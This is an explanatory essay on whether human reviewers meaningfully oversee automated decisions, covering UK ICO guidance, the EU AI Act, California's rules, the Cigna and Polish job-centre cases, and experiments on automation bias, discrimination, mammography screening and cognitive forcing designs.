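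The guidance was still not final in mid-November 2026. The ICO closed its consultation on 29 May, and its list of guidance in development, *Technology*, gave winter 2026 as the date for the final version. A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). On 13 November, the Information Commission's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's products on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming".

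The previous guidance stays available until the final version appears, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The law firm Burges Salmon expected that code before the end of 2026 in its commentary, *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* (2026). The wording of the five criteria may therefore change, but the ICO was already telling organisations under the old law that a token gesture was not enough.

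### One hiring round, two kinds of decision

The ICO published its findings on recruitment on the same day as the draft guidance. They draw on voluntary talks with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. Most of the employers believed that their tools only supported decisions, and pointed out that hiring managers looked at scores on a dashboard and chose by hand who advanced.

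The ICO concluded that employers were in practice using the tools to make solely automated decisions. When there were many applications, managers spent their time on the candidates with high scores. The ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates, and in some cases nobody intervened at all. The employers could not consistently show how they prevented managers from relying too heavily on the scores.

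The ICO illustrates this pattern with the manager described earlier, who studies the "green" candidates and glances at the "red" ones. Legally, this one hiring round contains two kinds of decision. A green candidate whose answers the manager weighs up has had a meaningful review, while a red candidate rejected at a glance has received a solely automated decision, even though the same manager used the same dashboard for both. The "amber" candidates could be in either group, depending on whether the manager opened their answers.

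The review is better at catching weak candidates wrongly scored as green than strong candidates wrongly scored as red. The manager reads the answers of candidates scored as green but pays little attention to those scored as red, even though wrongly rejected candidates most need a reviewer.

The findings don't show how common the pattern is, because the employers volunteered and the ICO doesn't say how many fell short. Surveys of employers and businesses are not much help either, because they depend on how organisations describe themselves. The ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), cites government research in which 84% of organisations that had adopted AI said they checked its outputs and 67% reported significant checking. It also cites a 2024 survey in which only 1% of UK businesses reported automated decision-making. The ICO suggests that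 this figure is low because many systems keep some human involvement. Given the recruitment findings, it seems at least as likely that employers call some of these systems "decision support" just because a person clicks to confirm the output.

### Review everyone, or admit that the system decides

The ICO says employers can lawfully either make sure that a person is meaningfully involved in each decision about each candidate, or accept that the decisions are automated and provide the safeguards that Article 22C requires. Under those safeguards, employers must tell candidates about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

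The UK's reform made it much easier for organisations to fully automate decisions. Under the old article, as in the EU, a solely automated decision needed one of the three exceptions. UK organisations may now automate most significant decisions with the safeguards in place. Tighter conditions apply if the decision uses especially sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. Organisations also cannot justify solely automated significant decisions using "recognised legitimate interest", a legal basis for pre-approved public-interest purposes.

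In a hypothetical case, an employer receives 1,000 applications. Reviewing each one properly takes five minutes, or about 83 hours in total. If the employer instead declares the process automated and 50 rejected candidates object, handling the objections at 20 minutes each takes about 17 hours. An employer that accurately counted its managers' time might well choose to declare the process automated and provide the safeguards.

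The candidates would bear some of the risk of that choice. A safeguard that begins with an objection helps only people who know that a system made the decision, suspect it was wrong and have the energy to complain. Article 22C also requires "human intervention" without setting a standard for its quality, so a careless employer could respond to an objection by approving the same decision again without examining it.

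Openly automated decisions may serve an applicant better than a pretended review. If a loan office told a parent that a system had rejected the application and that a person would look at any new evidence, the parent could send in payslips. If an officer instead confirms the rejection without reading the application, the parent gets no real review, and the office doesn't see the need for an objection because it believes a person has already decided. The ICO considers that the safeguards are still required in this situation, but an employer that has misclassified its process is unlikely to have provided them.

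The ICO's reasoning seems to allow an employer to combine the two, by giving green and amber candidates a real human review and openly automating decisions about red ones. This is because the ICO classifies each decision separately. The employer would have to know which treatment each candidate had received and tell the candidate.

### The AI Act makes oversight a duty

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in 2024, requires that people be able to oversee any high-risk system, and an organisation cannot choose safeguards instead. The high-risk list includes systems used in recruitment and systems that assess people's creditworthiness, so it would cover the loan office's scoring system. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 mostly concerns the provider.

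| Part of Article 14 | What it requires | Design or person? |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 1 | The provider designs the system, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use | Design |
| Paragraph 2 | Oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Neither: it sets the purpose |
| Paragraph 3 | Measures match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider builds them in, or identifies them for the deployer to carry out, or both | Design, and the deployer's organisation |
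| Paragraph 4(a) | Overseers can understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies | Person, with help from design |
| Paragraph 4(b) | Overseers can remain aware of automation bias | Person |
| Paragraph 4(c) | Overseers can interpret the output correctly | Person, with help from design |
| Paragraph 4(d) | Overseers can decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Person's power to act |
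| Paragraph 4(e) | Overseers can intervene or bring the system to a safe stop | Design, and the person's power to act |
| Paragraph 5 | For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it | Person, in each case |

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. The EU AI Act requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of this tendency, not that they resist it.

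All five items in paragraph 4 describe what the provider must ensure overseers are "enabled" to do, such as understand, interpret and override the system, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. A provider could meet this requirement with clear instructions, a readable display and a working override button. If the loan officer then confirmed every recommendation without reading it, the provider would not necessarily have broken Article 14, because its duty was to make good oversight possible.

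Paragraph 5 is the exception, because it requires at least two people to review each case. It applies to systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by matching a face on camera to a database. EU or national law can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum where two checks would be disproportionate. The Act also requires the logs of these systems to identify the people who verified the result. Those records are evidence that two people were present, but not that the second looked at the face before agreeing with the first.

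### What the deployer owes

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system operates, and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk of the kind the Act covers. It must keep any automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months.

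The word "support" in the Act may be important. An officer with four hundred files to clear by evening may have competence, training and authority, but it is hard to argue that the office has supported that officer's oversight. The Act doesn't specify whether support includes enough time, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own staff.

The 2026 amendment to the Act, known as the AI Omnibus, weakened a separate duty on training. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that organisations previously had to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to support its development, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The Omnibus did not change the Act's core obligations, so the people a deployer assigns to oversee a high-risk system must still have the necessary competence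 and training.

The provider of a high-risk system comes closest to having to prove that human review works. It must test the system for compliance with the Act's requirements, including Article 14, and its technical documentation must contain an assessment of the oversight measures needed. An authority could reasonably ask the provider how it knows that people can "effectively" oversee the system. Some deployers, including public bodies and organisations that score people's credit, must also describe their oversight measures when they assess the system's impact on fundamental rights.

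But the Act sets no minimum catch rate (the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides). It also doesn't explicitly require deployers to test whether their reviewers notice errors. A loan office could hire qualified officers, train them, give them authority, write a good description of their work and never find out whether they would have caught the mistake about parental leave. Whether that complies with the Act depends on how authorities and courts interpret "effectively". No court has ruled on this because the duties don't apply yet.

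### Later dates and unfinished standards

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Under the Omnibus, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as recruitment and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU product safety law. The December 2027 date applies to the loan office.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that systems in the listed categories that reach the market before 2 December 2027 fall under the requirements only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private lender that buys a scoring system in 2027 and doesn't substantially modify it could therefore use it for years without Article 14 applying, though the GDPR would still apply to the lender's decisions.

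Future of Privacy Forum reports that legislators postponed the high-risk rules partly because technical standards were late. The Act relies on European standards bodies to turn its broad phrases into detailed requirements, and a provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the rules that standard covers. The Omnibus requires the European Commission to request unified standards for the AI Act and existing product laws, so that companies do not have to follow two sets.

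A standard could settle much of what Article 14 leaves open about human oversight. It might require a provider to test the interface with real reviewers and report how many planted errors they found, or it might require only a clearly labelled override button. A provider could use either to show that people can oversee its system, but only the test would produce evidence that reviewers actually catch errors.

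### California's three conditions

California uses human review in the same way as data protection law, but its regulator defined a reviewer in binding rules. Rijo reports that the California Privacy Protection Agency finalised its regulations on "automated decisionmaking technology" in July 2025, and that businesses must comply with the duties on such technology from 1 January 2027. The regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement.

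To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision. They must review and analyse the output together with any other information relevant to the decision. They must also have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If the person doesn't meet all three requirements, the business is using automated decision-making technology, and for significant decisions it generally has to notify people and let them opt out. In some cases, it can avoid offering the opt-out by letting people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

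| | European guidelines | ICO draft guidance | California regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Guidance on a statute | Draft guidance on a statute | Binding rules |
| What the reviewer must know | Enough to be competent to change the decision | The system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | How to interpret and use the output |
| What the reviewer must look at | All the relevant data | Relevant data and factors behind the decision | The output and any other relevant information |
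| Power to change the decision | Required | Required | Required |
| Record of the involvement | How much and at what stage | How the person was involved | Not part of the definition |

California's wording best covers a case like the parent's when the same facts are applied to hiring. A tool marks a candidate down for an employment gap, which the covering letter explains was parental leave. The letter is clearly relevant "other information", so a manager who looked only at the score and the employment dates would not count as involved. The ICO's draft calls for more knowledge of the system, including its limitations, which could lead a manager to suspect that the tool handles career gaps badly.

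A manager in California could also read and analyse the letter, misunderstand it and reject the candidate. That would still count as human involvement, because all three conditions concern what the manager knows, does and is allowed to decide. None of the three definitions requires an employer to show that its managers usually get such cases right.

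## Does adding a human reviewer improve decisions?

Rules that require a human reviewer are based on the assumption that the reviewer will improve at least some decisions. In two large deployments, one in Polish job centres and one at a US health insurer, people signed off on a system's output and seem to have rarely changed or rejected it. The figures from these deployments suggest that reviewers did little, but they don't show how many decisions were wrong. Testing whether reviewers improve decisions requires knowing the right answer for each case and comparing the reviewed decisions with what the people or the system would have decided alone.

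### Profiling in Polish job centres

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what kinds of help they could apply for. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) describes the system, which gave a score from 0 to 8 to each of 24 pieces of information, such as age, disability and time out of work. Much of this information came from an interview in which the questions sounded open but the clerk had to pick each answer from a fixed list. The question about what mainly kept someone from returning to work had 22 permitted answers. The scores put 2% of people in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

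The designers meant the system to advise clerks, who would make the final decision. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that clerks changed fewer than one profile in 100. GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights around the world, describes the system as allocating help "automatically", which is closer to how clerks used it than to what its designers intended.

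HIIG reports that many clerks treated the computer's profile as final, while others treated it as one part of a broader assessment. Some adjusted the profile to suit what the unemployed person expected. If a clerk did this by choosing different answers during the interview, the system would produce the profile the clerk wanted, and the clerk wouldn't need to change it afterwards. The count of changed profiles could therefore miss some of the clerks' influence. The count also reflects the rules, which made it difficult to move someone to another profile.

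It is hard to believe that clerks changed so few profiles because the system was usually right. *Are the algorithms misleading?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) found that the system failed basic methodological standards. The data about unemployed people were unreliable, and the designers misapplied a psychometric model, misconceived the main variable, and fitted the formula to their prior assumptions rather than to the results of their analyses. These flaws are a good reason to distrust the profiles, but they don't show how many were wrong, or how many a careful clerk would have changed.

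### 1.2 seconds per claim

In many US states, a doctor must review a claim before a health insurer can reject it for medical reasons. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, handled this requirement. Cigna's PxDx system (short for "procedure to diagnosis") checks whether Cigna considers the test or treatment necessary for the diagnosis on the bill. If it doesn't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims, who signs the denial.

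According to internal documents that ProPublica saw, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes per claim. Former employees said that the doctors signed denials in batches without seeing patients' records, and one former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took 10 seconds.

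The sign-off had to be quick for the system to save money. Former executives told ProPublica that a conventional denial, reviewed by a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had simply paid many cheap claims. Cigna added a nerve test to the PxDx list after its officials estimated in 2014 that doing so would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million. If a conventional review cost even $200, reviewing those denials would have cost more than $3.5 million.

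Cigna disputes much of this account. In a public statement, Cigna Healthcare (2023) described PxDx as simple software that matches codes, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", and wrote that it covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. According to the statement, the review takes place after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it, and patients who saw an in-network doctor should not be billed for the denied amount. Cigna also wrote that it automatically pays the vast majority of claims that go through PxDx, and that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all its claims.

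Whether PxDx counts as AI matters little here, because a doctor can rubber-stamp the output of a simple code-matching program as easily as that of a neural network. A small share of all claims can still be a very large number of denials, and Cigna's percentages don't show how many of those denials were wrong.

ProPublica followed one denial that turned out to be wrong. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D blood test that had found a deficiency. The patient, himself a doctor, appealed. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency, though one would have been hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid. The second doctor evidently looked at more than the first had but still made the wrong decision. Cigna expected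 only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial, so most patients would never have got that far.

Patients who sued Cigna in California in July 2023 argued, among other things, that their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected the idea that an algorithm may make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button", finding that this reading conflicted with the plain language of the plan. The judge also let a claim under California law go ahead, noting that doctors who allegedly spend 1.2 seconds on each request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

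The patients' account of the facts is unproven, but at this stage of a US lawsuit the judge has to assume it is true. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing by both sides, Cigna's lawyers call the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and say that the medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. The judge had already dismissed the patients' claims for the unpaid benefits themselves and found that three of the six patients had never had an insurance claim go through PxDx.

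Two named patients were still suing Cigna in August 2026, when the two sides filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the patients' lawyers were due to ask the court in late October to let the two sue on behalf of a larger group. The existing schedule set the trial for November 2027. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

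### What rare overrides leave open

The override rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer is excellent or nearly useless. Suppose clerks change six profiles out of every 1,000. If the system got only those six wrong, the clerks caught every error and left every correct profile alone. If the system got 200 wrong, they caught at most 3% of the errors.

The time per claim is more informative. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so if the figure is right, Cigna's doctors did not review the individual claims in any ordinary sense. But the denials could still have been correct. If the PxDx list exactly matched what the insurance plans covered, a doctor who spent ten minutes on each claim would have denied the same ones. The blood test shows that the list was wrong at least once, but one appeal isn't enough to estimate how often.

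The same is true of the hiring managers the ICO described, who barely glanced at low-scoring candidates. These cases are strong evidence that a person's presence doesn't guarantee a review, but much weaker evidence about whether a real review would have led to better decisions.

### People, AI or both?

Researchers can answer that last question with experiments because they know the correct answers and can measure how well people and the AI do alone and together. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled over 300 results from more than 100 such experiments. They registered their plan before starting, which makes it harder for researchers to choose methods that produce the result they want.

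On average, people working with AI did modestly worse than the better of the two alone, although many people would expect them to do better. The pooled effect was a Hedges' g of −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation (the typical spread of scores), adjusted slightly for studies with few participants. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of −0.23 means that an average human-AI combination would score at about the 41st percentile of the better one working alone.

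The average is less useful than the results split by whether people or the AI performed better alone. People and AI together beat either one alone when the people were better, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

Some arithmetic shows one way this could happen. Take a loan office where every application has a right answer, accept or reject, and an override always switches one to the other. Let *a* be the share of applications the system gets right, *c* the officer's catch rate, and *f* the false override rate, which is the share of the system's correct outputs that the officer overrides. The share of final decisions that are right is then:

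*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The officer improves the decisions only if they correct more decisions than they make wrong, which requires (1 − *a*)*c* to be greater than *af*. The table shows the results for 1,000 applications with three different systems when the officer catches half of the system's errors and wrongly overrides one in ten of its correct outputs.

| Right without the officer | Errors the officer repairs | Correct outputs the officer spoils | Right with the officer |
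|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 150 | 70 | 780 |
| 900 | 50 | 90 | 860 |
| 950 | 25 | 95 | 880 |

The officer is equally skilled in every row, but as the system improves, there are fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs to spoil. With the 95% system, the officer improves decisions only if the share of errors they correct is more than 19 times the share of correct outputs they spoil. The table isn't a forecast, because real officers might adjust, for instance by overriding a good system less often. But it shows why judging the quality of a review requires knowing how good the system is.

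Vaccaro and colleagues chose a demanding comparison. It resembles synergy, the hardest of the three standards for oversight that Gaube and colleagues describe. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people with AI generally did better than people without it. An office that gives its officers a scoring system might therefore make better decisions than it used to and still fail this standard, because the system alone would do better.

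The losses appeared in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as a piece of text, showed significantly greater gains. Reviewing a loan or job application is a decision task. But many of the experiments gave people advice and asked for an answer, without assigning or training anyone to watch for the system's errors, so they test the use of AI more directly than its oversight.

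The harm each error does also matters. If the 25 decisions the officer corrected saved people from losing their homes, and the 95 right decisions the officer made wrong each delayed a small loan by a day, the result in the last row of the table might be a net benefit. Experiments that count right and wrong answers usually treat all errors as equally bad.

### Trials with chatbots

The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to 2023, so most involved older, narrower systems than the chatbots people now use at work. Two later trials tested large language models, the kind of AI behind those chatbots, on medical problems.

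In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett and colleagues gave 70 clinicians difficult cases to diagnose. Some clinicians used ordinary reference tools. Others worked with a customised version of GPT, which compared its diagnosis with the clinician's and pointed out where the two agreed and disagreed. Clinicians with ordinary tools scored 75% on average, compared with 85% for those who saw the AI's opinion first and 82% for those who gave their own opinion first.

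The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from the score of the clinicians who worked with it. The trial therefore doesn't show that the clinicians made the AI's results worse, and it gives no sign that they improved them. This fits the earlier pattern fairly well, since the AI clearly helped the people but they added nothing detectable to its performance. The interaction was also much richer than clicking to respond to a recommendation, because the system drew attention to disagreements.

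*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026) found a much larger loss. In the study, 1,298 members of the public read descriptions of medical situations and said what might be wrong and what to do. Some had help from one of three language models, and the others used whatever sources they liked. When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than participants without them.

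These participants played patients in an imagined emergency, not reviewers, so the trial doesn't measure oversight. But it shows that a willing person can get poor answers while working with a system that has the knowledge to give good ones. The quality of interaction, in the sense used earlier for interactivity, was poor because participants sometimes left out details the model needed or didn't take up a correct suggestion.

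Both trials used models that developers have since surpassed. As models improve, the AI will outperform the person more often, and that is the situation in which Vaccaro and colleagues found losses. A reviewer can still help by knowing something the system was never given, like the loan officer with the new payslips, because even a better model can't use a document it hasn't seen. In most experiments the person and the AI look at the same material, which leaves out one of the best reasons for having a reviewer.

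### Professionals and a discriminatory system

Oversight should protect fairness as well as accuracy. The EU's AI Act expects overseers to reduce risks to fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested whether overseers do this.

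The researchers recruited 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a generic AI system that discriminated or one that the researchers had programmed to be fair. The researchers then held interviews and workshops with policymakers, experts on fair AI and some of the participants.

The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. Their oversight did not prevent discrimination when they used the discriminatory system. Their choices showed less gender bias with the fair system, but their own biases still affected the results.

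Overseers sometimes departed from the recommendations, so they weren't purely rubber-stamping. But they followed the generic system no less often than the fair one, which indicates that their departures weren't aimed at correcting discrimination. With the fair system, a reviewer could even reintroduce a bias that the developers had removed. Gaube and colleagues warn of this risk when they write that human oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies and biases.

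In this experiment, changing the system improved fairness more than having a professional check its recommendations. An employer could not have relied on its managers to correct a biased tool, even though they were experienced in their field.

The interviews help explain the result. The professionals put their company's interests ahead of fairness and seemed to need guidance on when to override a recommendation. An experiment can't fully reproduce a workplace where someone might lose a promotion over a bad override, or where a rejected applicant might sue. It is hard to say whether those pressures would make overseers more careful about discrimination or only about their own position.

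The discrimination may also have been hard to see in any single case. If a system marks women down slightly, each recommendation can look reasonable, and only someone who compares many decisions, like the loan office's analyst, is likely to notice. The experiment tested people who made individual decisions, so it is not evidence against oversight that compares many decisions.

### Mammograms with fewer readings

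In Swedish breast cancer screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, researchers tested whether AI could make some of those readings unnecessary. They randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either the usual double reading or screening with AI support.

In the AI group, the system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The system also marked suspicious areas on the images for the radiologists. A radiologist, not the system, decided whether to call a woman back for more tests.

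*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström et al., 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers et al., 2026) added two years of follow-up. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Some of these cancers are new, and others were already there when the radiologists read the mammograms.

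| | AI-supported reading | Usual double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000 women) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000 women) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000 women) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000 women) |
| Sensitivity: share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity: share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

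Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, and the share of healthy women who received false alarms was not noticeably larger. The follow-up was needed because some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, and a programme that found many of those could look successful while leading to needless treatment. If radiologists had missed dangerous cancers because they did fewer readings, those cancers should have turned up as interval cancers.

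The rate of interval cancers in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the researchers' test for showing that AI support was not meaningfully worse than double reading. It doesn't establish that AI support reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1, meaning no difference. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers over the two years. Some of the other 65 may be cancers that doctors would otherwise have found at a later screening, and some may not have needed finding. Longer follow-up could help distinguish between the two.

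MASAI is evidence against measuring oversight by the number of people involved. In the AI group, one radiologist instead of the usual two read most women's mammograms, and screening worked at least as well. A rule requiring two readers for every mammogram would have prevented this arrangement and made radiologists do tens of thousands of additional readings that seem to have added little.

At least one radiologist read every examination in the trial, and the AI never decided alone. The trial therefore tested going from two radiologists to one for most women, and doesn't show whether screening would work with none. The results also come from a screening programme with trained specialists and a system that had already done well in earlier studies, so they wouldn't justify a lender halving its staff.

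MASAI also does not isolate the effect of review quality. Unlike those in the other group, radiologists in the AI group saw risk scores and marks on the images, had fewer examinations to read and could give more attention to the riskiest ones. Any of these differences might account for the extra cancers detected. The radiologists may have reviewed better, or the system may have marked tumours that two unaided radiologists would have missed.

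### When a reviewer is worth adding

As in the loan office, someone reviewing mammograms or job applications improves the outcome by correcting more errors, or more serious ones, than they introduce. This is most likely when the reviewer is better at the task than the system or has relevant information the system lacks. It is least likely when the system is better and both look at the same material. MASAI's design partly follows this logic by assigning the second radiologist to the examinations where another look was most likely to matter.

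The case against relying on a reviewer's presence alone is therefore strong. Discrimination continued in the Joint Research Centre's experiment even with professionals present, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that people could worsen the results of a system that performed better than they did. The case for requiring high-quality review relies more on inference, because none of these studies improved only the review, with the same system and kind of reviewer, and then counted the harms. A rule about quality would also have to require good judgment about when to intervene, not only effort.

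## Why do reviewers let errors through, and what helps?

Reviewers let errors through for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not address another. Cigna's doctors reportedly spent about a second on each claim, so a better screen would not have helped them. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment decided each case separately but still failed to correct a discriminatory system.

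### When the machine answers first

One cause is automation bias, the tendency to trust a system over contrary evidence. A related tendency, anchoring, keeps people close to the first answer they see, whether it comes from a machine or a colleague. A loan officer who sees "reject" before opening a file may read it looking for reasons to reject. The two tendencies are hard to tell apart in practice because most systems show their answer first.

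Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested how far a wrong suggestion sways radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the details. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard reporting scale. With each image they saw a rating they believed came from a new AI product, though the researchers had simulated it. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

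| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the AI's suggestion was right. A hospital that observed its radiologists only when the AI was right could not have told which of them would catch a mistake. Even the very experienced readers got fewer than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms right, which Dratsch told RSNA, a radiology society, had surprised the team.

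The gap between the columns probably overstates the harm a little, because correct suggestions may have helped some readers answer correctly. The experiment also predates 2025, and its pretend product was wrong in 30% of the later cases, more than a hospital would probably tolerate.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a newer experiment in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Experience seems to have protected people better here than in Dratsch's experiment, although nine readers are too few to be sure.

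Experience takes years, so employers may hope that training can replace some of it. The AI Act expects overseers to be able to stay aware of automation bias, which a course could teach them about. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

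Doctors with sound recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those with the flawed set scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference across all six cases was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped, but flawed recommendations still lowered the trained doctors' scores.

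### Deciding before the answer appears

A more direct remedy for anchoring is to hide the system's answer until the reviewer has given their own. This is a "cognitive forcing function", a feature that interrupts quick judgment at the moment of decision and makes the person think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

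Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs on 199 online workers. Participants looked at a picture of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested what to swap and explained its suggestion. It identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

In one forcing design, participants made their own choice, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click to see it. The researchers compared these with two simpler designs that showed the suggestion and explanation immediately. One of the simpler designs also displayed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Other participants had no AI.

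| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's choice of ingredient when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Got both choices right when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of the AI's errors that people corrected when picking the ingredient. People who never saw the AI's suggestion still did far better on the same questions, and the designs recovered less than half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing the AI's wrong suggestions.

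Across all questions, forcing made no significant difference. The AI was right on three quarters of them, and judging by the averages, people in the forcing designs did slightly worse on those, picking the right ingredient about 67% of the time compared with 72%. Forcing seems to have raised both the catch rate and the false override rate, so it would suit a system whose errors do serious harm better than one whose errors are minor.

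Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64), though on average no more difficult. Buçinca and colleagues also found that people tended to do best on cases the AI got wrong when they used the designs they liked and trusted least. An office that let staff vote on a design might therefore reject the one that would help them catch the most mistakes.

Forcing also helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who got both choices right from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Among the rest, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both groups, however, got better at picking the ingredient.

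The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first beats a 30-second wait. The experiment also dates from 2021 and used a task with nothing at stake. Later results are mixed. The literature review in *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, describes a test in which 373 participants judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. In Everett and colleagues' trial, clinicians who gave their own opinion first scored no higher than those who saw the AI's first.

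Deciding first can also take a lot of time. Even a 30-second wait on each of four hundred loan files would take up three hours and twenty minutes of the officer's day, and forming an opinion on each file would take much longer. An officer without that time could type "reject" into every box and then look at the system's recommendation. The log would then record two clicks per file instead of one, even though the officer had given the file no more thought.

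### Explanations that persuade

In Buçinca's experiment, people using the simpler designs corrected only 8% of the AI's wrong ingredients, even though those designs included explanations. Many designers had expected explanations to solve the problem, because a reviewer who can see the system's reasons should be able to spot the bad ones.

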